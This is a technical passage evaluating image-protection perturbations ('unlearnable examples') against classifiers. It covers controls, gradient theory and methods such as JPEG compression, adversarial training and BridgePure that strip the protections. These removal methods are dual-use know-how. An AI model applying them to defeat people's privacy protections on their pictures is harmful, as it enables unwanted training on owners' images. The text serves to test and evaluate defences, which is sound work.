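Huang and colleagues also protected only the birds in CIFAR-10. With class-wise noise, the trained network mislabeled almost every clean test picture of a bird but rarely labeled a cat or a plane as a bird. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with their own perturbations and found close to 0% accuracy on birds, with the other classes mostly unaffected. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with PIL.

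An accuracy near 0% is below chance, probably because the network has learned to predict "bird" when it detects the perturbation. A clean bird has no perturbation, so the network gives it one of the other nine labels, for which it has learned real features. The below-chance score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to recognize birds. When PIL covers all ten classes, no class has the advantage of real features, and the network assigns most test pictures to a few labels, such as car, bird and truck.

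The right comparison is a model trained without the protected pictures. A new classifier trained without any birds can't learn the label "bird", so it scores 0% on them. By that standard, the perturbed birds contributed almost nothing. The 50 protected faces did contribute something, because this network identified those people 16% of the time, and one trained without their faces could not have identified them at all.

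Single-class protection can also depend on when training stops. Huang and colleagues took ship images from CIFAR-10, perturbed them, and added them to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training but lost that ability later, so an adversary who kept the early checkpoint would have a model that could still recognise many of them.

All of this assumes that the owner controls every picture in the class. The photographer may control every picture of the petrel, but not of sparrows. People rarely control every picture of their own faces, because friends and employers post pictures too.

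### The clean-only control

When clean pictures of the same classes remain, accuracy on the mixed set reveals little by itself. The tester also has to train a model on the clean part alone. Huang and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Protection ratio | Clean part only | With sample-wise protected pictures | With class-wise protected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
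| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

Judging by the control column, 10,000 clean pictures are enough for 84% accuracy, whatever the other 40,000 contain. Accuracy collapses at 100% because no clean pictures are left. From the mixed columns alone, the protection would seem to fail until the last step and then suddenly work.

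Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for eight protections. At 80% protection, accuracy stayed above 80% for seven of them and was 79.80% for robust error-minimising noise. For PIL at 10% protection, the mixed model scored 92.33% and the clean-only model scored 90.83%. Their scores were 89.73% and 87.69% at 50% protection, and 74.81% and 68.78% at 90%.

Protected pictures add a little, so both groups go too far when they conclude that the pictures add little or nothing. In the table above, every mixed model scores higher than its control, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Across the eight protections and nine ratios that Liu and colleagues tested, the mixed model did better in 61 of 72 comparisons, when it should do better in only about half if the protected pictures contributed nothing.

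The share of gain removed still works here if the clean-only control replaces the starting score. For PIL at 90% protection, with a clean ceiling of 92.11%, it is

$$\frac{92.11 - 74.81}{92.11 - 68.78} = 74\%$$

PIL therefore removes about three quarters of the accuracy that the 45,000 originals would have added. At 10% protection, the formula gives no useful result, because the originals add only 1.3 points and the mixed model happens to score above the ceiling.

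Most of these comparisons rely on differences of one to three points, which is about how much training runs vary. Liu and colleagues report results for PIL at nine protection ratios in two tables that disagree. The results are 76.97% and 74.81% at 90% protection, and 83.72% and 87.18% at 70%. If the tables come from separate runs of the same recipe, the differences across all nine ratios imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points per run.

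The reported control accuracies vary even more, from 68.78% to 77.96%. They should not depend on the protection under test, because each control model is trained only on the 5,000 clean pictures left at 90% protection. The highest value is the control for both autoregressive noise and self-ensemble protection, while the other six lie between 68.78% and 71.12%. Pictures protected with autoregressive noise seem to add only 1.6 points over their own control, but they would add about 9.5 over a typical one. A tester should train the control with several seeds and compare every protection with the average accuracy of those runs.

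### Set size and training steps

The clean-only control has fewer pictures than the mixed run and also trains for fewer steps, because removing 90% of the training set shortens each epoch. With batches of 128 pictures, 100 epochs take about 39,000 steps on 50,000 pictures and about 4,000 steps on 5,000. The mixed model may do better just because it trained for longer.

The tester can repeat the clean pictures until the set is as large as before. The number of steps then matches, but the control trains on each clean picture 1,000 times instead of 100 and may overfit. No schedule can match both the number of steps and the number of times each picture is used at the same batch size.

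The choice of control can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues plot a control with resampled clean pictures, which reaches 88.56% when 40% of the set is clean. In their tables, the control for PIL at the same ratio, apparently without resampling, scores 84.21%. The model trained on both clean and protected pictures scores 88.43% in that table, so the protected pictures add about four points over the tabled control but nothing over the resampled one.

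It makes sense to run both controls and report both differences. A third control could put the perturbations on photographs of unrelated subjects and mix those with the clean pictures, which would keep the steps, the passes and the shortcut the same. If the real protected pictures gave higher accuracy than these fillers, the extra accuracy would have to come from their content. The unrelated subjects could themselves affect training, so this control should supplement the other two.

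### How many clean pictures the protected ones are worth

Accuracy is an awkward unit for the contribution of protected pictures, because the same number of extra pictures helps a small training set much more than a large one. Liu and colleagues convert the contribution into clean pictures instead. Let $A_c(n)$ be the accuracy from $n$ clean pictures, and let a mixed set with $n_c$ clean and $n_u$ protected pictures reach $A_{\text{mix}}$. The clean-equivalent value of the protected pictures is the number $m$ that solves

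$$A_c(n_c + m) = A_{\text{mix}}$$

and each protected picture is worth $m/n_u$ clean ones. For PIL at 90% protection, the group estimates that 45,000 protected pictures are worth fewer than 5,000 clean ones, so each is worth less than 0.11.

Interpolating between the reported accuracies gives a lower figure. Training on 5,000 clean pictures gives 68.78% accuracy, and training on 10,000 gives 80.04%. Training on the mix gives 74.81%, which is 54% of the way between them, so the 45,000 protected pictures are worth about 2,700 clean ones, or one clean picture for every 17 protected ones.

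The group also states that, in mixtures with 10% to 80% clean pictures, the protected pictures are never worth more than an extra 20% of clean data. This limit is informative when 45,000 pictures are protected, but when only 10,000 are protected, each could be worth as much as an original without exceeding it.

The same interpolation works for the other seven protections. The last column below uses the median of the reported controls at each size to reduce the effect of unusual runs. For PIL, the mixed accuracies come from the group's comparison of all eight methods, where the accuracy at 90% protection is 76.97% instead of 74.81%.

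| Protection | All protected | 80% protected | 90% protected | Clean-equivalent value of 45,000 protected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82% | 82.15% | 70.37% | 200 |
| NTGA | 30.22% | 81.13% | 71.49% | 700 |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 23.92% | 81.62% | 74.30% | 2,100 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.24% | 79.80% | 74.86% | 2,400 |
| PIL | 12.87% | 82.26% | 76.97% | 3,500 |
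| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | 84.96% | 79.55% | 4,800 |
| Error-maximising noise | 19.11% | 83.92% | 80.40% | 5,400 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94% | 85.70% | 82.47% | 7,800 |

A one-point error in accuracy changes most of these values by about 500 pictures, so the first two can't be distinguished from zero. If the controls had too few training steps, all the values are too high.

The ranking of the methods nearly reverses when the share of protected pictures drops from 100% to 90%. Self-ensemble protection gives the lowest accuracy when every picture is protected and the highest when 90% are. Error-minimising noise and NTGA do the opposite. The rank correlation between accuracy at full protection and at 90% is about −0.9, and between full protection and 80% it is about −0.8. Eight methods with one run each can't establish a general law, but they show that a tester shouldn't use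 the fully protected score to choose a method for a mixed set.

One possible reason is that a network trained only on self-ensemble or error-maximising noise learns useful features but links them to the wrong labels, and a few thousand clean images could be enough to correct those links.

### Mixed data and pretrained models

Li and colleagues ran the mixed test on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights and averaged the results over five seeds. On CIFAR-10, their clean-only accuracy rises steadily from 67.57% with 5,000 pictures to 83.13% with 45,000, so it is easier to convert an accuracy into a number of clean pictures. The clean ceiling is 84.10%.

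| Training data | 50% protected | 90% protected | All protected | Clean-equivalent value of 45,000 protected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part only | 80.02% | 67.57% | – | – |
| BAIT | 81.11% | 71.88% | 14.40% | 3,400 |
| GUE | 81.79% | 74.50% | 23.17% | 6,000 |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 81.48% | 74.91% | 54.20% | 6,700 |
| Error-minimising noise | 83.04% | 77.28% | 61.82% | 11,100 |
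| Robust error-minimising noise | 82.69% | 79.81% | 74.46% | 19,400 |
| TUE | 83.54% | 82.97% | 82.72% | 35,000 |

BAIT, which trains its noise on wrong labels, does best at 90% protection. The adversary reaches 71.88% accuracy, but only 4.3 points of that come from the 45,000 protected pictures, and the rest comes from the clean ones. TUE hardly protects, since each of its pictures is worth nearly 0.8 of a clean one. Pictures protected with error-minimising noise are together worth almost no clean pictures in the tests from random weights, but about 11,000 in these fine-tuning tests. The two groups used different recipes, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

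In this table, the order at 90% protection is the same as at 100%, whereas in the tests from random weights the order nearly reversed. A pretrained model that does well when every picture is protected must have either kept what it knew or learned from the pictures, and that learning would also help it on a mixed set. Networks trained from random weights mostly end near chance on fully protected data, so small differences between their scores may depend on how they mislabel pictures rather than on how much they learned.

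In the reported results, BAIT lowers accuracy below the clean-only control by 0.07 points at 10% protection, 0.03 points at 20% and 0.53 points at 30%. The first two differences are negligible, and the third can't be interpreted without a standard error across the five seeds.

### The gradient theorem and its assumption

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why protected pictures should neither help nor hinder learning from clean ones. Let $\alpha$ be the protection ratio, $L_u$ the average loss on the protected pictures and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean ones. The training loss is

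$$L = \alpha L_u + (1-\alpha)L_c$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. For a small step, the change in the clean loss is the product of its gradient and the change in the weights:

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

The theorem assumes that the two gradients are perpendicular throughout training. Their product is then zero, which leaves

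$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

This has the same effect as a step on clean pictures alone with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\alpha$. At 90% protection, the network learns from the clean pictures at a tenth of the usual speed per step, but it takes ten times as many steps per epoch as a clean-only run.

To see how much the assumption matters, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the gradients and $\rho$ the length of the protected gradient divided by that of the clean one. Without the assumption,

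$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big[(1-\alpha) + \alpha\rho\cos\varphi\big]$$

When 90% of the data is protected and the gradients have equal length, the bracket is 0.1 if the gradients are perpendicular. It is 1 if they point the same way, in which case a step on the mixed set helps as much as a step on entirely clean data. If the cosine is −0.11, the bracket is about zero and learning on clean pictures stops. At high protection ratios, even a cosine close to zero can therefore matter.

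In the group's own measurements, the assumption fails early in training. In the first epoch, the average cosine was above 0.99 for five of the eight protections: robust error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise, NTGA, self-ensemble protection and autoregressive noise. In the third epoch, it was still 0.94 for error-maximising noise, 0.85 for self-ensemble protection and nearly 1 for autoregressive noise. Those three also give the highest accuracies on mixed data at both 80% and 90% protection. This fits the general formula, in which protected pictures help as long as their gradients align with those of clean pictures.

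Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so the early cosines may matter more to an adversary than the later ones. But the measurements come from networks that started with random weights and trained on fully protected data. They also compare each batch with protected copies of the same pictures, while the theorem concerns clean pictures and protected copies of different ones. A pretrained network whose early layers filter out the noise might keep the gradients aligned for longer. That would fit TUE's high clean-equivalent value, but the alignment has to be measured.

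The later cosines are also incomplete evidence, because they leave out the gradients' lengths. PIL's cosine was −0.08 by the tenth epoch. If the gradients were equally long and 90% of the pictures were protected, that would slow learning on the clean pictures by about three quarters, yet the mixed model beat its control. The protected gradient was probably much shorter by then, because the network already fitted the protected pictures. In that case, the angle between the gradients would hardly matter, and the theorem's conclusion would hold without its assumption.

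A tester can check this during the mixed run by computing separate gradients for one clean batch and one protected batch every few steps, then recording the cosine between them and the length of each. These values are enough to calculate the bracketed term in the formula. The formula predicts only the loss on clean training pictures, not accuracy on new ones.

### Can protected pictures do harm?

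An owner who wants privacy needs her pictures to contribute nothing to the model, while one who wants to deter scraping needs them to make it worse, so that the company does better without them. Most protections don't make the model worse at any protection ratio below 100%.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. They perturb images so that the classes overlap as much as the cap on perturbation size allows. On CIFAR-10, training on only the clean half of the training set gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with their perturbations lowered accuracy to 69.68%, while adding it with error-minimising noise raised it to 92.51%.

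A fall of 21 points is far too large to be seed noise. By the general formula, the protected gradient must have opposed the clean one for much of the training. That could happen if the network can't fit the protected pictures easily, because their loss and gradients then stay large. Training on wrong labels has a similar effect.

If the comparison with wrong labels is right, the damage should come late, after the network has learned from the clean half and begun to memorise the rest. The models trained for 100 epochs, and an earlier checkpoint might score much higher. A test of this claim should include the best checkpoint, chosen using separate clean pictures.

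It should also include other groups' runs, because the result differs from the rest of the evidence. Error-maximising noise and self-ensemble protection also push pictures towards other classes, under the same cap of 8/255. Liu and colleagues found that, at 50% protection, both methods left the mixed model one to two points above its control. The largest harm in any of their 72 comparisons was 2.7 points.

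Even real harm to the model would protect the owner only while the adversary kept her pictures. A company that removes the protected half gets back to 91.16% accuracy. It can do this without detecting perturbations, because it usually knows which site or account each picture came from. It can train without one source at a time and see whether accuracy on clean pictures improves. With thousands of sources, this takes thousands of training runs, and a source that supplies 1% of the data may lower accuracy too little to notice.

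Cai and colleagues want protected pictures to add nothing to the model rather than harm it. At each ratio, they train one model on the mixed set and another on only its clean part, and treat the difference between them as the information gained from the protected pictures. With FUSE, which spreads its perturbations over coarse and fine detail, that difference is very close to zero. On ordinary unfiltered pictures, it ranges from −1.1 to +0.8 points and averages +0.15 over nine ratios.

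The controls weaken this result. At 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% protection, the clean-only accuracies match those of Huang and colleagues to two decimal places, and so do the results for error-minimising noise. Both sets of figures were probably copied from the 2021 paper, which would mean that the two models in each comparison came from different laboratories. The control at 90% is also unusually high. Halving the clean pictures from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 6.3 for Li and colleagues and 11.3 in the PIL tests. New controls trained with FUSE's own recipe would show whether the difference is really so small.

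A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the protected pictures, or it may have learned something useful from them and something harmful that cancelled it out. Clean accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Liu and colleagues attacked the trained models with adversarial examples made in a single step, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. At 50% protection, the model trained with PIL pictures had higher clean accuracy than the clean-only model (89.73% against 87.69%) but lower accuracy under attack (45.33% against 59.69%). At 90% protection, the scores under attack were 19.60% and 48.56%. The protected pictures clearly changed the model, even where they slightly improved its clean accuracy. A company that cares about attacks would have a reason to avoid protected pictures, but one that checks only clean accuracy would not notice the problem.

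### Testing a small owner

At realistic ratios, the biggest difficulty is that the pictures being protected would barely change the overall score even without protection. In Li and colleagues' results, going from 45,000 to 50,000 clean pictures raises accuracy by only one point, so protecting the last 10% could lower it by at most one point.

With a standard deviation of 1.1 points per run, a tester would need about 19 runs with the extra pictures and 19 without them for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. If the owner supplied so few pictures that they added only 0.1 points, the same test would take about 1,900 runs of each kind. More stable training would reduce these numbers, but a single pair of runs would rarely be enough.

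It is better to score the model on the images for which the owner's pictures should matter most. For the photographer, these are unpublished pictures of her rarer species, and for a person, they are new photographs of their face. The tester can also protect many small owners at once, as in the test with 50 faces, and average the results.

Two runs can then share a training set. The tester randomly splits the chosen owners into two groups, protects one group in the first run and the other in the second, and compares each owner's score with and without protection. The overall ratio stays about the same in both runs, and differences between owners cancel out. A third run without any of these owners' pictures is the clean-only control.

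## Cleaning the data before fine-tuning

The company in the bird example can alter the pictures before fine-tuning by compressing them, converting them to greyscale or rebuilding them with a generative model. It can also change the training procedure so that small patterns matter less. Each kind of cleaning relies on an assumption about the perturbation.

| Cleaning | What the adversary does | Assumption about the perturbation |
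|---|---|---|
| Compression, low-pass filtering | Discards fine detail | It sits mostly in fine detail |
| Greyscale | Keeps only the brightness of each pixel | It depends on colour |
| Augmentation | Crops, masks or blends pictures at random | It stops working when part of it is missing or mixed |
| Generative purification | Rebuilds each picture with a model of natural pictures | It looks unlike natural pictures |
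| Adversarial training | Trains on the worst small change to each picture | It is no larger than those changes |
| Orthogonal projection | Removes the patterns that a linear classifier finds | It is a simple pattern shared by a whole class |

A method that defeats one protection can fail on another. Cai and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 pictures protected with one-pixel shortcut, and it gave only 11.08% clean test accuracy because the change to the pixel is far larger than the changes the network trains against. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one picture over another, gave 76.40% because it often covers the pixel. On pictures protected with error-minimising noise, adversarial training gave 84.80% and CutMix gave 26.19%.

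Compression takes the least computation of these methods. JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, which removes weak patterns and alters the protective noise the owner added. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) compared protected pictures with their originals before and after compression, and found that JPEG had replaced the optimised noise with errors that looked random. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression against 12 protections and restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73% on average.

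### The matched control

Cleaning also damages pictures that carry no perturbation, so the tester needs a matched control, a clean ceiling measured on originals that went through the same treatment. For a treatment $T$, the adversary's total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{prot}}(T) = \big[A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{clean}}(T)\big] + \big[A_{\text{clean}}(T) - A_{\text{prot}}(T)\big]$$

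The first bracket is the damage from cleaning and the second is the protection that survives it.

The CIFAR-10 results for PIL and seven other protections, from Liu and colleagues, include the necessary control, which is training on unprotected images cleaned the same way. A ResNet-18 reaches 91.45% when trained on unprotected images without cleaning. Training on greyscale versions of images protected by error-minimising noise lowers that by 2.3 points, but greyscale lowers it by 2.6 points even on unprotected images, so none of the protection is left. Robust error-minimising noise did better against JPEG compression at quality 70, where the network reached 81.64% on protected images and 89.74% on unprotected ones. The compression accounts for 1.7 of the 9.8 points lost, and the surviving protection accounts for the other 8.1.

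Lowering the JPEG quality removes more of the noise but also more of the picture, so the adversary has to search for the best setting, and the matched control changes with that setting. Liu and colleagues tested seven added augmentations, nine JPEG qualities and four strengths of adversarial training. For each protection, the table shows the treatment that gave the adversary the highest accuracy.

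| Protection | No cleaning | Best treatment | Protected data, cleaned | Clean data, same treatment | Surviving drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82% | Greyscale | 89.15% | 88.84% | −0.3 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.24% | JPEG, quality 20 | 84.58% | 87.06% | 2.5 |
| Error-maximising noise | 19.11% | JPEG, quality 20 | 84.12% | 87.06% | 2.9 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94% | JPEG, quality 30 | 87.08% | 87.67% | 0.6 |
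| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | JPEG, quality 30 | 87.64% | 87.67% | 0.0 |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 23.92% | Adversarial training, 4/255 | 84.70% | 86.41% | 1.7 |
| NTGA | 30.22% | Adversarial training, 4/255 | 82.52% | 86.41% | 3.9 |
| PIL | 12.87% | Adversarial training, 4/255 | 83.36% | 86.41% | 3.1 |

The adversary reaches at least 82% against every protection, and the noise itself accounts for at most four points of the loss. Picking the highest of 20 results slightly overstates the adversary's performance, but by far less than the 50 to 80 points that cleaning recovers.

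The owner may also reasonably care about the total loss, because an adversary who must compress the pictures to use them loses those points as a result of her protecting them. PIL's total loss of 8.1 points has some value to her, but if a paper reports only that figure, readers can't tell how little of the perturbation still works.

All these networks started from random weights. With a pretrained model, it may be best to leave the pictures uncleaned. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a CLIP model on CIFAR-10, with and without a low-pass filter. The model scored 79.21% before fine-tuning and 90.52% after fine-tuning on unprotected pictures. When the pictures carried error-minimising noise, it reached 90.19%, but filtering them first lowered this to 87.33%. Filtering made the result worse for all six protections in the comparison. A test of fine-tuning should always include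 using the uncleaned pictures among the adversary's options.

### Adversarial training at several strengths

The strength of adversarial training is $\rho_a$, the largest change that the training procedure may make to each pixel value. Liu and colleagues varied $\rho_a$ from 2/255 to 16/255. Most of the perturbations had a cap of 8/255, including all those in the table below except autoregressive noise.

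| Training data | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.31% | 86.41% | 80.59% | 60.15% |
| Error-minimising noise | 87.04% | 85.91% | 80.21% | 62.53% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 29.01% | 42.84% | 82.67% | 62.88% |
| Autoregressive noise | 71.07% | 73.11% | 71.72% | 64.29% |
| PIL | 78.15% | 83.36% | 79.25% | 58.23% |

On clean data, adversarial training lowers the score by about 3 points at 2/255, 5 at 4/255, 11 at 8/255 and 31 at 16/255. Robust noise looks excellent at the weakest setting but has no effect at 8/255, where the score on protected data is two points higher than on clean data. At 16/255, adversarial training does so much damage that it is of little use.

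Fu and colleagues, who designed the robust noise, explain why it fails at 8/255. Let $\delta^u$ be the owner's perturbation, with a cap of $\rho_u$. If $\rho_a \ge \rho_u$, one of the changes open to the training procedure is $-\delta^u$, which cancels the perturbation and restores the original picture. The worst change must be at least as bad as that one:

$$\max_{\|\delta^a\|\le\rho_a} \ell\big(f(x+\delta^u+\delta^a),\,y\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)$$

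The network therefore can't reach a low adversarial loss on the protected pictures without also fitting the originals. Fu and colleagues conclude that the owner's cap must be larger than the adversary's, and tested their noise only up to 4/255. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a successor, SEM, and kept the 4/255 limit. Both papers assume an adversary who stops at half the strength that would defeat the noise, but nothing prevents the adversary from going further.

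Even within that limit, the owner has to guess what the adversary will do. SEM makes noise that withstands random changes up to a size the owner chooses. Under adversarial training at 4/255, accuracy was 31.92% when the owner had also chosen 4/255, but 62.09% when she had chosen 3/255 and 67.52% when she had chosen 1/255. The paper describes the effect of a wrong guess as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-point loss of protection. Robust noise has a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues generate it while randomly cropping and flipping the pictures. Under adversarial training at 2/255, the network reached 25.41% accuracy on this noise, but 91.69% on noise made without the crops and flips, close to the 92.37% it reached on clean data.

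The inequality also helps to check surprising results. FUSE, the protection by Cai and colleagues, caps its noise at 8/255, yet adversarial training on the protected data gave only 10.80% accuracy, against 84.99% on clean data. If the training strength was at least 8/255, a network that fails on clean pictures must also have had a high worst-case loss on the protected ones. Either the training collapsed, or its approximate search for the worst change never came near the change that cancels the noise. An adversary could try to fix both problems. The tester can investigate by recording the training loss and repeating the run with a more thorough search.

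The matched control must use the same training recipe as the protected run, as well as the same strength. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained at 8/255, as Liu and colleagues did, but with three search steps per picture instead of seven and a different learning-rate schedule. They reached 87.16% on clean data, nearly seven points more than Liu and colleagues, and 87.07% on robust noise. Comparing a protected score from one laboratory with a clean score from the other would make the protection look several points stronger or weaker than it is, just because the recipes differ.

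### Projecting out linear patterns

Yu and colleagues had found that a linear model could fit the noise of most protections almost perfectly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turned this into a cleaning method. They first train a linear classifier on the protected pictures for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, this gives a matrix $W$ with ten columns, one for each class, and 3,072 rows, one for each colour value in a picture. They then compute a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular and span the same ten directions, and remove those directions from every picture:

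$$x' = (I - QQ^\top)\,x$$

The adversary then trains the classifier they want on $x'$. Clean pictures also lose ten of their 3,072 dimensions, and accuracy on them falls from 94.37% to 90.16%.

Projection raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% against class-wise error-minimising noise, within 0.2 points of the matched control. It also raised accuracy to 87.99% against synthetic linear patterns. Accuracy reached only 65.17% against sample-wise error-minimising noise and stayed at about 26% against robust noise.

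The method fails on robust noise even though a linear model fits that noise perfectly when given the noise alone. The adversary sees only the sum of picture and noise, where a pattern repeated across 5,000 pictures is much easier to find than a different pattern on each picture. An owner can therefore avoid this method by not reusing patterns, but that doesn't help against the other methods in the list.

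### Rebuilding the pictures

Generative purification makes the weakest assumption about the form of the noise, but it often needs extra data. DiffPure adds random noise to a protected picture until it masks the perturbation, then removes both with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into natural pictures. D-VAE separates the perturbation from the picture with a network trained only on the protected pictures. In one comparison on nine CIFAR-10 protections, accuracy reached 83% to 90% with D-VAE and 88% to 91% with AVATAR, which resembles DiffPure.

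AVATAR, however, uses a diffusion model trained on 50,000 unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures, and an adversary who has those doesn't need the protected ones. Another method, LE-JCDP, adapts its model on 10,000 pictures from the test set. Results like these show that the information can be recovered in principle, but a test of a realistic adversary has to count the extra pictures among the adversary's resources. Wang and colleagues, who developed Shallow Semantic Camouflage, also think that needing extra data and elaborate models limits the use of such methods at scale.

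### Leaked pairs and BridgePure

The comparison above comes from *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which requires far fewer clean pictures. The adversary has a large protected set, a few unprotected pictures of the same kind, and access to the owner's protection tool. The adversary runs the tool on the unprotected pictures to get pairs of original and protected versions, and does not need to know how the tool works.

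The pairs are used to train a diffusion bridge. Whereas an ordinary diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, the bridge learns to turn a protected picture into its original. After training, it takes a new protected picture and brings it closer to its original in 40 steps. Because it starts from the protected picture rather than a heavily noised version, it keeps details that DiffPure blurs.

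On CIFAR-10, the group cleaned 40,000 protected pictures and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The clean ceiling was 94.01%.

| Protection | Protected | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 23.79% | 93.64% | 93.73% | 93.87% |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 13.85% | 93.76% | 93.84% | 93.93% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.52% | 93.86% | 92.48% | 93.56% |
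| Robust error-minimising noise | 20.96% | 84.34% | 92.69% | 93.50% |
| Error-maximising noise | 9.51% | 86.81% | 87.62% | 92.91% |

With 100 pairs, the method reached 93% accuracy against the synthetic patterns. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy reached 50% with 100 pairs and 69% with 200, below a ceiling of 74.27%. The method also worked on photographs of 100 people. Protection had lowered accuracy from 87.84% to between 1.7% and 3.2%, and 500 pairs, about five per person, restored it to between 82% and 88%.

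The adversary could instead add the unprotected pictures to the training set. Adding 500 of them gave 49.3% on average over nine CIFAR-10 protections, while using the same 500 to train a bridge gave 91.9%. Most of the gain therefore comes from what the adversary learns about the tool from the pairs.

Two details favoured the adversary. For each CIFAR protection, Wang, Lu and colleagues report the best of four settings. For some protections, they also computed the noise for the leaked and target pictures together, which an adversary running the tool separately could not do. To check whether this mattered, they computed the noise for three protections without the leaked pictures. With 500 pairs, accuracy was still at least 93% for two of them. For the third, error-maximising noise, accuracy was 80.20% with 500 pairs and 93.07% with 4,000.

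A matched control is harder to build here because a bridge that has learned to subtract a pattern may damage an original by subtracting one that isn't there. One option is to add random noise of the same size to the originals, train a second bridge on the resulting pairs, and use it to clean the noisy copies. The control hardly matters for the 93.9% result, but it would help explain results such as the 84.34% for robust noise.

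Many papers assume that the adversary has no pairs, as Liu and colleagues do for PIL. For the photographer, this holds only if no unprotected picture of hers is available anywhere, including old posts, prints and files sent to clients, or if nobody else can run her tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already objected to the second condition. *LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, also exploits the wide availability of protection tools to find and remove perturbations.

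A tester can measure how much this assumption matters by varying the number of pairs, say 0, 20, 100 and 500, and their source. The source matters a lot. A bridge trained on CIFAR-100 pairs and used on CIFAR-10 brought accuracy to 90.26% for synthetic linear patterns, but to only 30.22% for robust noise. Bridges also transferred poorly between different classifier protections. For the photographer, useful sources to compare would be her own older pictures, other people's pictures of the same species, and pictures of other animals.

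Mixing protections does not prevent cleaning. When the tool chose at random among five methods for each CIFAR-10 picture, accuracy was 61.60% without cleaning, and cleaning with 250 pairs raised it to 93.00%. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest secret random settings, checks on who owns the uploaded pictures, and decoy pictures that mislead the bridge, but have not tested these ideas.

### Why a fixed list tests too little

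FUSE withstands a long list of cleaning methods, but the main question remains open. Accuracy on FUSE-protected CIFAR-10 was 12.23% after cleaning with D-VAE, 10.50% after projection, and at most 14.35% with augmentations. Cai and colleagues make the noise by removing a random band of frequencies at each step and requiring the rest to protect the image, so a low-pass filter is close to what the noise was trained to withstand.

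Outside that range, the protection is weaker. With JPEG at quality 10 and a low-pass filter, accuracy was 54.56% on FUSE and 82.24% on clean pictures, so FUSE removed 38% of the gain over chance. On the fine-tuned CLIP model without filtering, FUSE lowered accuracy from 90.52% to 86.24%, removing 38% of the gain from fine-tuning. The projection results also have a problem with their controls. The clean score and the scores for the four older protections match those in the 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues to two decimals, so they probably come from that paper, while the FUSE score must be new.

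A fixed list of cleaning methods has three weaknesses. The data owner can design noise to survive every method on it. Testers also usually apply the methods one at a time, although the pipeline by Dang and colleagues did far better than either of its parts alone. Finally, the list covers only today's methods, and the adversary can wait for later ones.

An adaptive test starts from the protection instead of the list. The tester reads the algorithm, or at least runs the tool, and tries to work out what the noise depends on. If it depends on colour, the tester removes colour. If it works only when the adversary trains at less than 8/255, the tester trains at 8/255. If the tool always gives the same output for the same picture, the tester tries to learn the inverse from pairs of original and protected pictures. FUSE is an obvious candidate for this test, since a small generator network computes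 its noise from the picture. It was not among the fourteen classifier protections tested with BridgePure.

The tester then tunes the strength of each promising treatment, combines the best ones, and tries them with pretrained weights. The tester must choose the winner using separate clean validation pictures, then rerun it with new seeds and a matched control. Ideally, someone other than the protection's inventor does this, with a stated amount of time and computation. A low score after this search is much better evidence that the protection works than a low score on ten standard treatments, though a method nobody has thought of could still defeat it.

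### Does it help to make the adversary pay?

Liu and colleagues accept that networks will always find some way to learn from protected pictures, because the visible content is still there. But they consider it "a practical victory" if an adversary has to use computationally intensive adversarial training and still doesn't fully recover accuracy, especially as PIL takes about 40 seconds to protect CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with seven search steps for each picture needs roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

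The argument is right that most companies that scrape pictures will not study one photographer's protection, and that a little extra work may be enough to make them skip her pictures. But the work that matters is the work required by the easiest effective method. JPEG compression takes almost none, and it reaches 87.08% against self-ensemble protection. Against PIL it reaches 76.71%, less than seven points below the best result from adversarial training.

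BridgePure is also inexpensive. Training a bridge on ImageNet-sized pictures took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU, and cleaning a batch of 64 took 138 seconds. Cleaning the photographer's 5,000 pictures would therefore take about three more hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is roughly $54, or about one cent per picture. The same bridge could then clean similar pictures from other users of the tool for about $6 per 5,000.

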